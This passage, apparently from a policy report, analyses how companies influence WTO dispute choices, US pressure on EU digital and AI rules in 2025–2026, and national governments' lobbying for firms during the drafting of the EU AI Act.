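Other factors made more difference. The odds of a case were almost seven times higher if the barrier largely closed a market, for example through a ban or quota. They were roughly 40 to 57 times higher with a related Section 301 petition, although part of this effect is automatic because the law requires some petitions to go to the WTO.

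For the second part, Ryu and Stone examined all 906 companies that appeared in the Fortune Global 500, a ranking of the world's largest firms by revenue, during the years they studied. They searched WTO documents and newspaper articles by computer and found that 255 of these companies had a stake in a dispute. They then compared each company's spending on lobbying in the United States across years. A company spent about $0.9 million to $1.1 million more a year when the United States brought a case on the company's side, and about $0.5 million to $0.9 million more when the United States was defending a rule the company liked. These are large increases, since the average company in the data spent only about $620,000 a year.

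Companies that opposed the US government's position in a dispute did not significantly increase their lobbying spending. In cases that the United States brought, lobbying by companies on the American side averaged $23.9 million, compared with $3.3 million on the foreign side. USTR therefore hears mostly from companies that agree with its position.

Lobbying was also associated with delay, but only on the defending side. Each extra $1 million that defending companies spent lowered the chance of a settlement in a given year by about 5 per cent. Ryu and Stone calculate that spending $8.2 million would lower it by 41 per cent. They appear to have added the 5 per cent reductions, but effects in this kind of model multiply, which gives a reduction of about a third. The estimate is also imprecise, and its confidence interval only just excludes no effect.

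A dispute over Japanese steel shows how long companies can benefit when their government delays complying with a WTO ruling. In 1998 American steel makers asked for extra duties on Japanese steel, which they said was selling at unfairly low prices. The US government imposed the duties, Japan complained to the WTO, and by 2001 both the panel and the Appellate Body had ruled largely in Japan's favour. The United States repeatedly asked for more time to comply, and the dispute was still open in 2017. In 2008 the steel maker Nucor disclosed lobbying on a measure that would have required the president to delay or reverse implementation of a WTO ruling.

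Lobbying didn't predict who won before a panel. Ryu and Stone take this as evidence that lobbying works through pressure, because companies passing on information about strong cases should have won more often. But their appendix reports that campaign contributions did predict wins. The estimate is more than four times its standard error and holds after correcting for which barriers became cases. They mention this result only in a footnote, although it weakens their argument against the theory that lobbying conveys information.

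Ryu and Stone's results support the claim that politically active companies influence American policy on WTO disputes, but not their conclusion that these companies largely control it. They measured each company's lobbying on all subjects, including taxes. A dispute with a lot of money at stake will also attract more lobbying and be harder to settle, even if the lobbying has no effect. Their data leave out smaller firms, trade associations and unions, and include no comparable figures for other countries.

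### Facts and legal work

Brutger argues that companies influence the choice of cases mainly through bureaucratic subsidies, meaning that they do part of the government's work on a case. They find the barrier, estimate the lost sales, research the law and sometimes draft the legal arguments. This saves the government money and can show officials that the case is strong.

Suppose a case about country B's heater rule costs $4 million to bring, and winning would be worth $10 million to the company and $3 million to country A's ministry. A strong case has an 80 per cent chance of success and a weak one 20 per cent, but only the company knows which this is. The ministry wouldn't file alone even if it knew the case was strong, because it would expect to gain only $2.4 million. If the company offers $3 million worth of legal work, the ministry's cost falls to $1 million. The offer is also good evidence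 that the case is strong, because the company could expect only $2 million from a weak case, so it would lose money by spending $3 million on one.

This signal is less reliable when a company can gain from a case even if the complaint fails. For instance, tobacco companies helped pay for WTO complaints against plain cigarette packaging, and they could benefit if the litigation made other countries hesitate to adopt it.

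Brutger interviewed 38 officials, trade lawyers and other experts from six continents. A Canadian official told him, "we don't find out about trade problems until the industry tells us". A former USTR general counsel said the agency doesn't go looking for complaints. A USTR official estimated that finding the facts accounts for half to three quarters of the cost of a case, and much of the sales data needed is confidential to the companies. One lawyer thought private parties paid about 80 per cent of the cost of a typical WTO dispute, and 95 per cent in a dispute between Brazil and Canada over the aircraft makers Embraer and Bombardier.

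Brutger's main example is the American case against the EU over genetically modified food. European delays or restrictions had allegedly affected 15 products made by Monsanto, an American producer of genetically modified crops. American companies had been asking for a WTO case for years. A USTR official told Brutger in 2009 that the companies' chief executives met USTR and agreed to support the litigation. The companies then paid for and completed a "laundry list" of research and legal tasks. USTR went ahead with more confidence in the case and at a much lower cost to itself.

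In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unlawfully delayed its approval decisions. It did not rule on whether the foods were safe. The United States had its own reasons to sue, because American farmers grew and exported these crops, and it might eventually have sued without Monsanto's help. The official's account suggests that the companies' work affected the timing of the case and perhaps its strength, but it doesn't establish that they changed the government's basic aim.

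Brutger also tested his theory on Davis's data for 1995 to 2004, which has 1,635 observations, each covering one barrier in one year. Officials told him they prefer to challenge broad barriers because one case can help many companies. But a barrier to a single product usually gives one company a strong reason to pay for the work, while the many companies hurt by a broad barrier can each wait for others to pay, which is the problem Olson described. If companies' contributions matter, barriers to a single product should lead to more cases than broad ones.

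In a hypothetical case against Mexico over a severe barrier, Brutger's model estimates a 34 per cent chance of a WTO complaint if the barrier affects one product and a 10 per cent chance if it affects more than one. The chance rises from 6 to 17 per cent as the earnings of the industry's richest firm go from one standard deviation below average to one above. Campaign contributions had no significant effect.

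These results fit Brutger's theory but do not prove it. A barrier to a single product may be easier to challenge legally because the discrimination is more obvious. Brutger also had no direct data on who paid for legal work, so he used the richest firm's earnings as a substitute, but a rich firm can also afford lobbyists.

### What would decide between pressure and help

Both mechanisms can operate in one case, and Brutger describes them as complementary. But they have different implications for whether a company has bought a government's help or only made that help easier to provide. If pressure decides which cases the government brings, officials pursue complaints they would otherwise consider less worthwhile. If companies' help decides, officials choose cases that serve their own aims, but from a selection that favours companies with money and lawyers.

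The disagreement about campaign contributions might come from differences between the two models. Ryu and Stone covered seven more years, while Brutger accounted for the richest firm's earnings and whether a barrier affected one product. Running both models on the same barriers and years would show whether the effect of contributions remains. But because firms can use their earnings to pay for either kind of influence, researchers would also need to know who did the legal work in each case, including cases the government declined to bring.

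The record of wins can't show whether companies influence USTR mainly through pressure or through the information they provide. USTR officials told Brutger that they look for "slam dunk" cases, and he cites a success rate of nearly 90 per cent for complaining governments. If officials file almost nothing but strong cases, most will succeed regardless of how much companies lobbied. A better test would be to have independent lawyers rate the strength of many complaints, including rejected ones, without knowing which companies had lobbied. Among the complaints USTR accepted, the heavily lobbied ones should be weaker on average than the rest if pressure matters most, and at least as strong if companies' information matters most.

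Changes in USTR's budget could provide another test. With more lawyers, USTR should depend less on companies for legal work and bring more cases for industries that can't supply it. If USTR chooses cases mainly because of political pressure, a larger budget should make little difference to whose cases it brings.

Ryu and Stone have one good argument that doesn't depend on these tests. Most of the lobbying in their data targeted Congress, and campaign contributions give USTR no information about foreign rules. But public records of lobbying and contributions would miss most of the help that Brutger describes. His interviews are more direct evidence of how officials choose cases, although officials have an obvious reason to say they chose on the merits. On the present evidence, the facts and legal work that companies provide clearly matter, and political pressure probably has some additional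 influence in the United States.

### Firms that turn to a foreign government

A company that objects to a rule made by its own government can't ask that government to challenge the rule at the WTO. Eckhardt and De Bièvre studied two cases in which companies persuaded a foreign government to sue the companies' own authorities.

In the 1990s, Antigua and Barbuda attracted online betting companies with low taxes and a licensing system. By about 2000 it had more than 100, mostly with American owners and customers. The United States then restricted online sports betting, although it still allowed some American companies to take online bets on horse races. The betting companies had little influence in Washington, where casinos, religious groups and professional sports leagues opposed them. The betting companies' American lawyer, Mark Mendel, suggested a WTO case. An association of 50 betting companies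 took the idea to Antigua's government and agreed to pay the legal costs.

Antigua filed the case in 2003 and won. The United States didn't change its laws to Antigua's satisfaction, and in 2013 the WTO authorised Antigua to retaliate by suspending protection for American intellectual property. The companies supplied the idea, the lawyer and the money, and there would probably have been no case without them. But Antigua also had a strong interest of its own, because betting employed more than 4,000 of its 80,000 people and the American restrictions were destroying those jobs.

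In the second case, the EU imposed extra duties on Chinese footwear in 2006 at the request of European manufacturers, and extended them in 2009. European brands and retailers that imported shoes from China had lobbied hard against the duties. When that failed, they joined their Chinese suppliers in approaching the Chinese government, which wanted assurance that it had a good chance of winning a complaint. The companies paid for a legal analysis and met Chinese officials several times before China filed the complaint in February 2010.

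The panel rejected most of China's claims but upheld some important ones. The importers got what they wanted when the duties expired in April 2011, several months before the panel reported, so its ruling can't have caused the expiry. At most, the pending case may have discouraged the EU from extending the duties again.

Eckhardt and De Bièvre conclude that companies turn to a foreign government only when their own won't listen, and that they need money, good organisation and a foreign government that stands to gain. They chose the two cases because companies had played a leading part, so the cases show that this can happen but not how often. One trade expert told them he saw several such disputes a year.

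### The case for letting companies complain

Companies that want to sell abroad have a reason to oppose protectionist rules, and may be the only ones who know about those rules. European shoppers, for example, gained little from duties on Chinese shoes. A company may be attacking a bad rule even if its motive is purely selfish. The United States sued the EU over its banana import rules, although the countries losing exports were in Latin America. Eckhardt and De Bièvre cite a study according to which the head of Chiquita, an American fruit company, obtained the government's help in exchange for campaign contributions. The WTO nevertheless found that the European rules were discriminatory. Removing them was not good for everyone, since they had favoured growers in former European colonies.

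Companies' help also lets poorer countries bring cases they couldn't otherwise afford. Mexico's government, for example, initially doubted that it had a good case over restrictions on its avocados. According to Brutger, a Mexican company gathered the evidence that persuaded the government to file.

Another argument for requiring companies to go through their home government is that the government can refuse. Many investment treaties let a foreign company sue a government directly, but at the WTO the company must first convince officials in its home government, who also care about diplomacy and their own country's laws. USTR, for example, has reason to be careful about challenging a type of rule that the United States might want to keep for itself.

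This power to refuse protects the public in the complaining country better than the public in the country that made the rule. It works less well when officials hear only one side. Brutger's interviewees could confirm just one instance of companies lobbying against a WTO complaint, partly because governments prepare complaints in secret. Dominant companies are the most likely to be heard, while industries of many small firms often can't organise well enough to be heard.

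A WTO panel is a further check because it can rule for the defending country, as it did for Japan in the film dispute. Section 301 has no equivalent check when USTR acts outside the WTO, as the United States threatened to do over the EU's digital rules in 2025. A foreign regulator may then have to give in to a complaint that it could have defeated before a panel.

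## American pressure on European digital and AI rules, 2025 and 2026

From February 2025 the American government pressed the European Union over three laws. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to act against illegal content and disinformation. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes duties and prohibitions on a few very large digital companies, called gatekeepers, so that smaller firms can compete with them. The AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and developers can follow the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet them.

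### The February 2025 memorandum

In the 2025 memorandum *Defending American Companies and Innovators From Overseas Extortion*, President Trump made it American policy to answer certain foreign fines, taxes and regulations with tariffs. The policy covers burdens that are discriminatory, disproportionate, or designed to move money or intellectual property from American companies to foreign governments and their favoured firms. Trump also told officials to look for foreign practices that "otherwise undermine" the competitiveness of American companies. A rule that treats every company alike could meet that description if it is expensive to follow.

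Two orders in the memorandum matter most for Europe. Trump told the Treasury, the Commerce Department and USTR to investigate whether European rules lead American companies to moderate content in ways that undermine free speech. He also told USTR to set up a process for American businesses to report foreign taxes and regulations that harm them disproportionately.

The reporting process is an open request for what earlier sections called a bureaucratic subsidy, since companies would find and describe the foreign rules for the government. It doesn't show that companies asked for the memorandum. The memorandum's first orders concern digital services taxes, which USTR had already investigated in Trump's first term, and it doesn't mention AI.

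### The US Mission's letter against the Code

The American government turned to the EU's AI rules in spring 2025. *US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the US Mission to the EU had written to the European Commission and several European governments. The Mission argued that the EU shouldn't adopt the latest draft of the code in its current form.

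Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli report in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and offered to have American technology experts explain its concerns to EU officials. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reports a much larger demand, citing a person familiar with the letter who said the Mission wanted the EU to pause the whole AI Act until it had dealt with the American objections.

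The letter isn't public. A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving it, but the details come from unnamed people, and the accounts differ. Agence Europe's *European Commission will not back down on implementation of Code of Practice* describes the Mission as insisting that the EU withdraw the Code, a stronger demand than asking for a different draft.

### What the companies had asked for

In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the Code "unworkable and infeasible" and said Meta wouldn't sign it as it stood. He also said that the American administration was ready to defend American technology companies, and added, "Obviously we're going to make sure that they understand what we experience." Kaplan came close to announcing that Meta would use its home government as a proxy, but his remarks don't show what Meta told the administration or whether anyone acted on it.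 An executive at Alphabet, Google's parent company, said that the Code's requirements on copyright and outside testing of models went too far.

Papers that lobbyists filed in the German parliament's lobby register are much more specific. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains a list of proposed amendments:

- Developers should be free to choose whether outside experts test their most advanced models.
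- They should report only confirmed serious incidents, and not "near-misses".
- They should be able to give ranges for the amount of training data they used, where the draft called for precise figures.
- Harmful manipulation should come off the list of risks that every developer of such a model must assess.
- Developers should not have to send the authorities a detailed risk assessment four weeks after first notifying them of a model, because training would often still be under way.

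An earlier paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, opposed six-monthly reports on whether developers were following their own safety plans and a commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on assessing risks. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objected to copyright rules that might apply outside Europe and to publishing exact parameter counts, a measure of a model's size.

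The Mission and the industry lobbyists agreed that the Code was too burdensome. In the paper on the third draft, the lobbyists still saw the Code as a potentially practical way to comply and wanted to change particular measures, whereas the Mission, if the reports are right, wanted to stop the draft and perhaps the Act too.

Publishing the letter would help settle how much of it came from companies. Any government that dislikes regulation might call a code burdensome without a company's prompting, but if the Mission also complained about near-misses or the four-week deadline, it probably took those points from a company's lawyers.

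Companies also had good access to the people writing the Code. About 1,000 participants commented on the drafts, which independent experts prepared under the Commission's supervision. Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, accused large technology companies of pressing the Commission to weaken the Code. The groups also said these companies "enjoyed structural advantages" in the drafting. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, similarly accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. The Commission replied to the campaigners that everyone had the same opportunity to take part.

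The Code had already become weaker in one respect before news of the American letter broke. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent in March, people who had negotiated the AI Act for the EU's lawmaking bodies complained that the draft made it voluntary to assess many risks to fundamental rights and democracy, which they said lawmakers had never intended. If companies caused the change, they probably did so by lobbying the drafters directly.

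*US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official* (Kroet, 2025) reports that an official in the Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Code, called American companies "very proactive" and said their attitude hadn't changed under the new administration. The official had a reason to make the process look as if it was going well, but later events support this account for most of the companies.

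### Who signed the Code

The Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, as it stood in September 2026, lists 21 companies that signed all three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. They include the American companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral AI of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany.

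Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Code's safety and security chapter and, according to TechInformed, accused the rest of "overreach". Meta refused to sign any of the Code. It said the Code restricted innovation and, Kroet (2025) reports, that "Europe is heading down the wrong" path on AI. TechInformed also reports that no Chinese company was among the first signatories.

The American government's position in April was therefore closest to Meta's. Google had criticised the draft but signed the final version. xAI rejected two chapters but accepted the one that applies only to the most advanced models, even though the Mission had reportedly objected to the whole draft.

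A signature doesn't prove that a company liked the Code. The text changed between April and July, and a developer that refuses to sign must find another way to show that it complies with the Act and may face closer scrutiny. Legal certainty is also valuable because fines for developers of advanced models can reach 3 per cent of annual sales. Even so, companies that expected the Act to apply anyway were better off with a workable Code than with none. If the Mission had stopped the Code but not the Act, it would have made compliance harder for most of the American developers it was defending.

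### Tariff threats after the trade deal

In July 2025 Trump and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, agreed a trade deal. The following month Trump threatened to impose tariffs on countries that regulate American digital companies. He didn't name the EU. According to Euronews (2025), officials in Brussels had treated earlier threats as bargaining tactics, but found this one particularly alarming because both sides had already endorsed the deal in a joint statement.

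Trump also threatened to restrict exports of computer chips, according to *U.S.-EU Tech Tensions*, by Emily Benson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Benson writes that large platforms have long sought concessions on European rules, and infers that some may welcome the administration's use of "maximum leverage". American chip makers, however, had little reason to want export restrictions, since they would have lost sales.

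In December the administration offered a more explicit exchange. Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc's Tech Rules* (2025) reports that American officials had made clear they wouldn't lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its digital rules. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, replied that the EU had adopted its rules democratically and would protect its "tech sovereignty".

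USTR then named European companies it might retaliate against, including DHL, SAP, Amadeus, Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. In a social media post, USTR said these companies had enjoyed free access to the American market for years and that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services. A person familiar with the plans said USTR was also preparing an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act.

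Naming companies could turn European firms into advocates for an American demand, like the tariff on a few large exporters in the earlier example. Mistral AI would have been in an odd position because it had signed the Code and competes with the American developers that would gain from weaker European rules.

### The 2026 talks and the Google fine

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency powers law. The administration then relied more on Section 301. Trump kept making threats in the meantime. Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reports one against EU countries planning new digital services taxes.

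The two sides also began a new dialogue on technology regulation. In a June report, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, treated a Section 301 case against the DMA as an option if the dialogue failed. ITIF blamed the dispute on the EU's "entrenched intransigence". The Commission had repeatedly refused to repeal the DSA or DMA but, according to Benson, had indicated that it might enforce them less strictly. That left room to negotiate, since a regulator can delay a case, accept a weaker remedy or impose a smaller fine without changing the law.

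*US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported on 21 July that 25 American lawmakers had asked Trump to open trade investigations. They wanted both the DSA and the DMA investigated, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million, the largest total it had imposed on a company under the DMA. RedState's *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), a partisan but detailed account, divides this into €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to purchases outside Google's app store. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said the same day that the Commission's actions might undermine the trade deal (Moroses, *USTR Says EU's Google Actions Cast Cloud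 On US Trade Deal*, 2026).

Trump responded on 24 July, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). DW quotes him as writing that the United States was not a "PIGGYBANK" for Europe and that "we will immediately initiate a 301 Investigation". He expected the investigation to reverse the fines and probably lead to a substantial tariff.

ITIF (2026) welcomed the announcement and pointed to the lawmakers' letter. In October an advocacy group called Public Policy Solutions began a television and digital campaign, costing at least $100,000, in favour of the investigation. The group also wanted the government to review federal contracts with European companies. Companies often exert influence through think tanks and campaign groups, so support from these two is weak evidence of independent opinion unless their donors are known. The public requests for an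 investigation came from lawmakers and groups like these. It is plausible that Google wanted one, but this is an inference.

### Whether USTR opened the investigation

USTR doesn't appear to have formally opened the digital investigation by early December 2026. Under the Trade Act, USTR opens the case, so a presidential announcement isn't enough. When USTR (2025) began investigating Brazil in July 2025, it published a notice listing the practices it would examine, including digital trade, ethanol and illegal deforestation. There is no sign of a similar notice on European digital rules. On 28 November, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), an opinion piece that strongly favoured the investigation, still urged the administration to start by "formally initiating" it.

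The investigation's scope is unsettled. Trump complained about fines on American companies, and the lawmakers named the DSA and DMA. An investigation based on either statement could leave out the AI Act.

A separate Section 301 case against the EU has gone much further. In March 2026 USTR opened investigations into 16 economies over excess manufacturing capacity. On 25 November it decided against 14 of them, including the EU, according to The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). USTR proposed a tariff of up to 15 per cent on European goods, or 20 per cent if it finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory. These tariffs aren't yet in force, according to Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations* (2026). USTR is taking comments until 5 January 2027 and will hold a hearing starting on 25 January.

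American officials linked steel tariffs to digital rules in 2025. They could use the gap between 15 and 20 per cent in the manufacturing case, which isn't about digital rules, in the same way without opening a digital investigation, though nothing yet shows that they have.

### Why Washington might have acted anyway

American officials had at least three reasons of their own to oppose European rules, and each best explains a different part of the pressure.

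The administration's opposition to the DSA is consistent with its views on speech. Trump and Vice President JD Vance have both opposed removing people from online platforms, which became a major issue for their supporters after Twitter banned Trump in 2021. Jim Jordan, who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, wrote repeatedly to EU leaders about the effect of European policies on Americans' free speech. But concern for speech explains little of the anger over payments in Google's app store or the objection to a Code about copyright and model testing.

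Trade bargaining explains the tariffs better than it explains the demands to ease digital rules. Trump has complained about unfair trade since long before Google existed. Townhall quotes him saying in a 1987 interview that people were tired of "other countries ripping off the United States". But if the administration had complained about digital rules only to gain leverage, we would expect it to drop those complaints in return for something it wanted more. In December 2025 it instead offered lower steel tariffs in return for easier digital rules, so easing the rules was probably one of its real aims.

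Rivalry over who sets global rules is the most convincing explanation for the pressure on Europe's AI regulation. Benson describes a long-standing view in both American parties that European technology regulation is discriminatory, and says Washington treats whether allies buy American or Chinese technology as a security matter. A government with these beliefs might well ask the EU to suspend the whole AI Act, even though most leading American developers later agreed to a code for complying with it.

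Companies may still have influenced the policy by drawing officials' attention to the Code and providing the technical objections, and Kaplan's statement makes it likely that Meta at least tried. The case that companies directed the policy is much weaker. If they had, the Mission would probably have asked for the amendments in the industry papers. The public record fits a government that already shared part of the companies' aim and may have relied on them for details.

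### Whether the American complaints were fair

If capture is defined as requiring harm to the public, reversing a discriminatory fine wouldn't be capture, so it matters whether the complaints had merit. According to Townhall, the French minister Benjamin Haddad described a large fine on Google as "a new revenue stream" that could reduce what member states pay into the EU budget. If the quotation is accurate, Americans have reason to suspect that some European politicians want the money. The DMA's gatekeeper rules were also aimed mainly at American companies at first, as Benson acknowledges.

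But the EU has also investigated the Chinese companies AliExpress, Shein, Temu and TikTok, and in 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million. RedState points to the €1.2 billion fine the same regulator gave Meta in 2023, but notes that the violations and legal findings differed. The totals alone can't prove discrimination, because American companies run many of the largest platforms in Europe.

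American authorities have reached similar conclusions about some of the same conduct. *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust* (Scott, 2026) notes that antitrust officials in both the US and Europe have recently won victories against Google over its app store. This overlap makes it harder to dismiss the app store part of the July fine as an attack on American success.

### What changed in Europe

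The Commission fined American companies despite the threats. In April 2025, two months after the White House memorandum, it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. A White House National Security Council spokesman called the fines "economic extortion". The larger fine on Google followed more than a year later, after the threats of August and December.

Anthony Whelan, who heads the Commission's competition department, denied in September 2026 that political pressure was holding back cases against American companies. He told the *Financial Times* that the Commission had no drawer full of cases it had postponed indefinitely, according to *В ЕК заявили, что следят за законностью деятельности американских компаний* (2026), a summary by the Russian state news agency ПРАЙМ. His denial is weak evidence, since he could hardly have said otherwise. The fines show that the Commission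 still enforces the DMA, but not whether it would have acted sooner or imposed larger fines without the threats. Researchers could investigate this by comparing the length of investigations and the size of fines for American and other companies before and after February 2025, although the number of cases is small.

The Commission missed its deadline of 2 May 2025 for finishing the Code, which the AI Office official attributed to requests for a longer consultation. Agence Europe's *European Commission postpones publication of 'General-Purpose AI Code of Practice'* mentions intense lobbying by large technology companies and the American letter among the difficulties around the draft. The delay of about ten weeks did little harm by itself, because the Code still appeared before the legal duties began on 2 August. The EU refused the Mission's reported demand to suspend the Act at that point.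 It postponed other parts of the Act through the Digital Omnibus in 2026, but European governments and companies had their own reasons for wanting that delay.

The EU made one clear concession on digital policy in the 2025 trade deal. According to Townhall, it agreed not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large online services pay European telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Townhall complains that members of the European Parliament were considering such fees again in November 2026.

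American pressure may also have strengthened European support for reducing dependence on American technology. Von der Leyen had favoured this since 2024, and in June 2026 the Commission proposed a package to build more chips and AI infrastructure in Europe. Scott argues that trust broke decisively over the American attempt to annex Greenland in early 2026, not over a technology dispute. Benson notes that Denmark and Germany had already begun moving to open-source software, although Europe still has no ready substitute for much American AI infrastructure. American companies that wanted milder regulation could therefore lose European customers because of their government's other actions.

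## National governments that speak for companies in European Union law-making

The French and German governments can vote on EU laws, so a company based in either country may be able to weaken a common European rule through its own government. The United States can threaten the EU over its laws but can't vote on them.

Most EU laws begin as a proposal from the European Commission. A proposal becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council of the EU agree on the same text. Voters elect the Parliament directly, while ministers vote in the Council on behalf of the 27 national governments.

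### Why four governments can be enough

The Council adopts about 80 per cent of EU laws by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. At least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, must vote in favour. Any 13 governments can block a law, and as few as four can do so if they represent more than 35 per cent of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, so a government can help to block a law without openly opposing it.

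Germany has about 19 per cent of the EU's population, France 15 and Italy 13. Together they have 47 per cent, but they can't block a law by themselves because the population requirement doesn't apply when fewer than four governments vote against. They need a fourth government, which can be from a country as small as Malta.

Four governments can gain by blocking a rule that would benefit the EU as a whole. Suppose a rule would cost a German company 100 a year and bring the EU's public 250, spread evenly over the population. Germany's share of the benefit is about 48, so its government gains by opposing the rule even if the company pays it nothing. If three other governments join it, and the four countries have 36 per cent of the EU's population, together they give up 90 and save 100. Germany can then compensate its partners with favours on other laws, while the EU as a whole loses 150.

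Opposing governments can often block a text without a formal vote. The government that holds the Council's six-month rotating presidency negotiates with Parliament for all 27 governments, and it has little reason to offer a text that it expects the others to reject. Much of this bargaining takes place in "trilogues", closed meetings between negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

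Companies can still reach the negotiators through national governments. *Byte by byte* (2023), by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, used freedom of information requests to the Swedish government to study lobbying during the trilogues on the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to member states. Meta had sent a 134-page document that copied the layout of the negotiators' working table, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the agreed text. This was an unusually literal bureaucratic subsidy, since an official could paste the wording into a national position. A Microsoft paper dated 13 October 2023 also responded to a change of approach that the press didn't report until 17 October.

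### Germany and car emissions in 2013

Until the voting rules changed in 2014, the largest countries could block laws even more easily, because three big member states were enough, according to Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*.

In 2009 the EU set a target for new cars of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre on average by 2020, but it still had to decide how manufacturers would reach it. On 24 June 2013 negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed that the limit would cover each manufacturer's whole fleet in 2020. National governments usually approve such deals as a formality. Three days later Germany persuaded the other governments to postpone their vote on the deal, after Chancellor Angela Merkel reportedly telephoned the prime minister of Ireland, which held the Council presidency. Merkel defended the move as protecting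 jobs.

Germany then proposed counting only 80 per cent of a manufacturer's new cars towards the limit in 2020, and all of them from 2024. Environment ministers agreed in October to reopen the deal. The compromise reached in November counted 95 per cent of new cars in 2020 and all of them from 2021, and gave manufacturers more freedom to use extra credits for very low-emission cars.

In October 2013 it emerged that three members of the Quandt family, BMW's largest shareholders, had given Merkel's party €690,000. The party and the family denied any connection with the car rules. The donations came more than three months after Merkel's intervention, so they can't have paid for it in advance, although a party may help an industry because it expects donations later. Any chancellor also had a reason to act because German manufacturers sold heavier cars than most rivals and employed hundreds of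 thousands of people. If this was capture, it was weak, because the limit survived almost unchanged.

### The paper against rules for foundation models

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act dealt mainly with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. In December 2022 the Council agreed that some requirements for high-risk systems should also apply to general-purpose AI, but left the details for later. Parliament went further in June 2023. It wanted duties for developers of "foundation models", which other companies can adapt to many tasks and which the final Act calls general-purpose AI models. Developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

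By October the negotiators were considering a tiered compromise. Independent auditors would regularly vet the most capable models, while others would have lighter duties. At a technical meeting on 10 November, several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the negotiators to drop this approach, according to *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament's representatives walked out. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, said he would have put the chance of a deal that day at "maybe 0% or 10%", according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

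France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper on 18 November that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* describes the paper as a U-turn and lists its main demands. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the Act in December, after a session of about 36 hours. The table compares the three governments' demands with the law that followed.

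| Demand in the joint paper | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| No rules for foundation models in the law itself | Binding duties for developers of general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones |
| Mandatory self-regulation through a code of conduct | The voluntary Code of Practice, alongside the binding duties |
| Penalties only after repeated breaches | Fines possible for a first breach, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
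| Published technical sheets on models | Technical documentation, and a public summary of the training data |
| A European body to oversee AI and write guidelines | An AI Office inside the Commission |

The three governments therefore lost on their central demand, but Parliament also gave up a lot. Only developers of models above a threshold of computing power have to assess and reduce wider risks, and the Act doesn't require them to hire independent auditors. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) claimed that GPT-4 was then the only model in the world above the threshold. In October, a think tank had estimated that about ten companies would fall into the strictest tier.

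Some of this narrowing might have happened without the joint paper, because the October compromise already reserved the strictest duties for the most capable models. Negotiators dropped the audits and reduced the number of companies covered after that compromise, so the three governments' pressure more plausibly caused those changes. But the negotiations were closed, and no record shows which concession Parliament made to whom.

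### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and a former minister

France and Germany said openly that they were defending domestic companies. France was defending Mistral AI, which was only a few months old, and Germany was defending Aleph Alpha, whose investors included SAP and Bosch. Whatever their reasons, both governments were proxies in the sense used here.

Mistral had 22 employees but good access to senior officials. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department just over two months after the company was created, and later dined with President Emmanuel Macron. Stanislas Polu, who founded another French AI company and was also at the dinner, wrote that for the first time in his life he could "say something one week" and see the state announce something based on it the next. His remark shows that the government listened to start-ups,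 but it doesn't mention the AI Act.

Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including the chancellor, Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models, and this became the German government's position. The company continued to lobby after the Act was passed, and its entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026) lists among its aims a German law that implements the Act with as little bureaucracy as possible.

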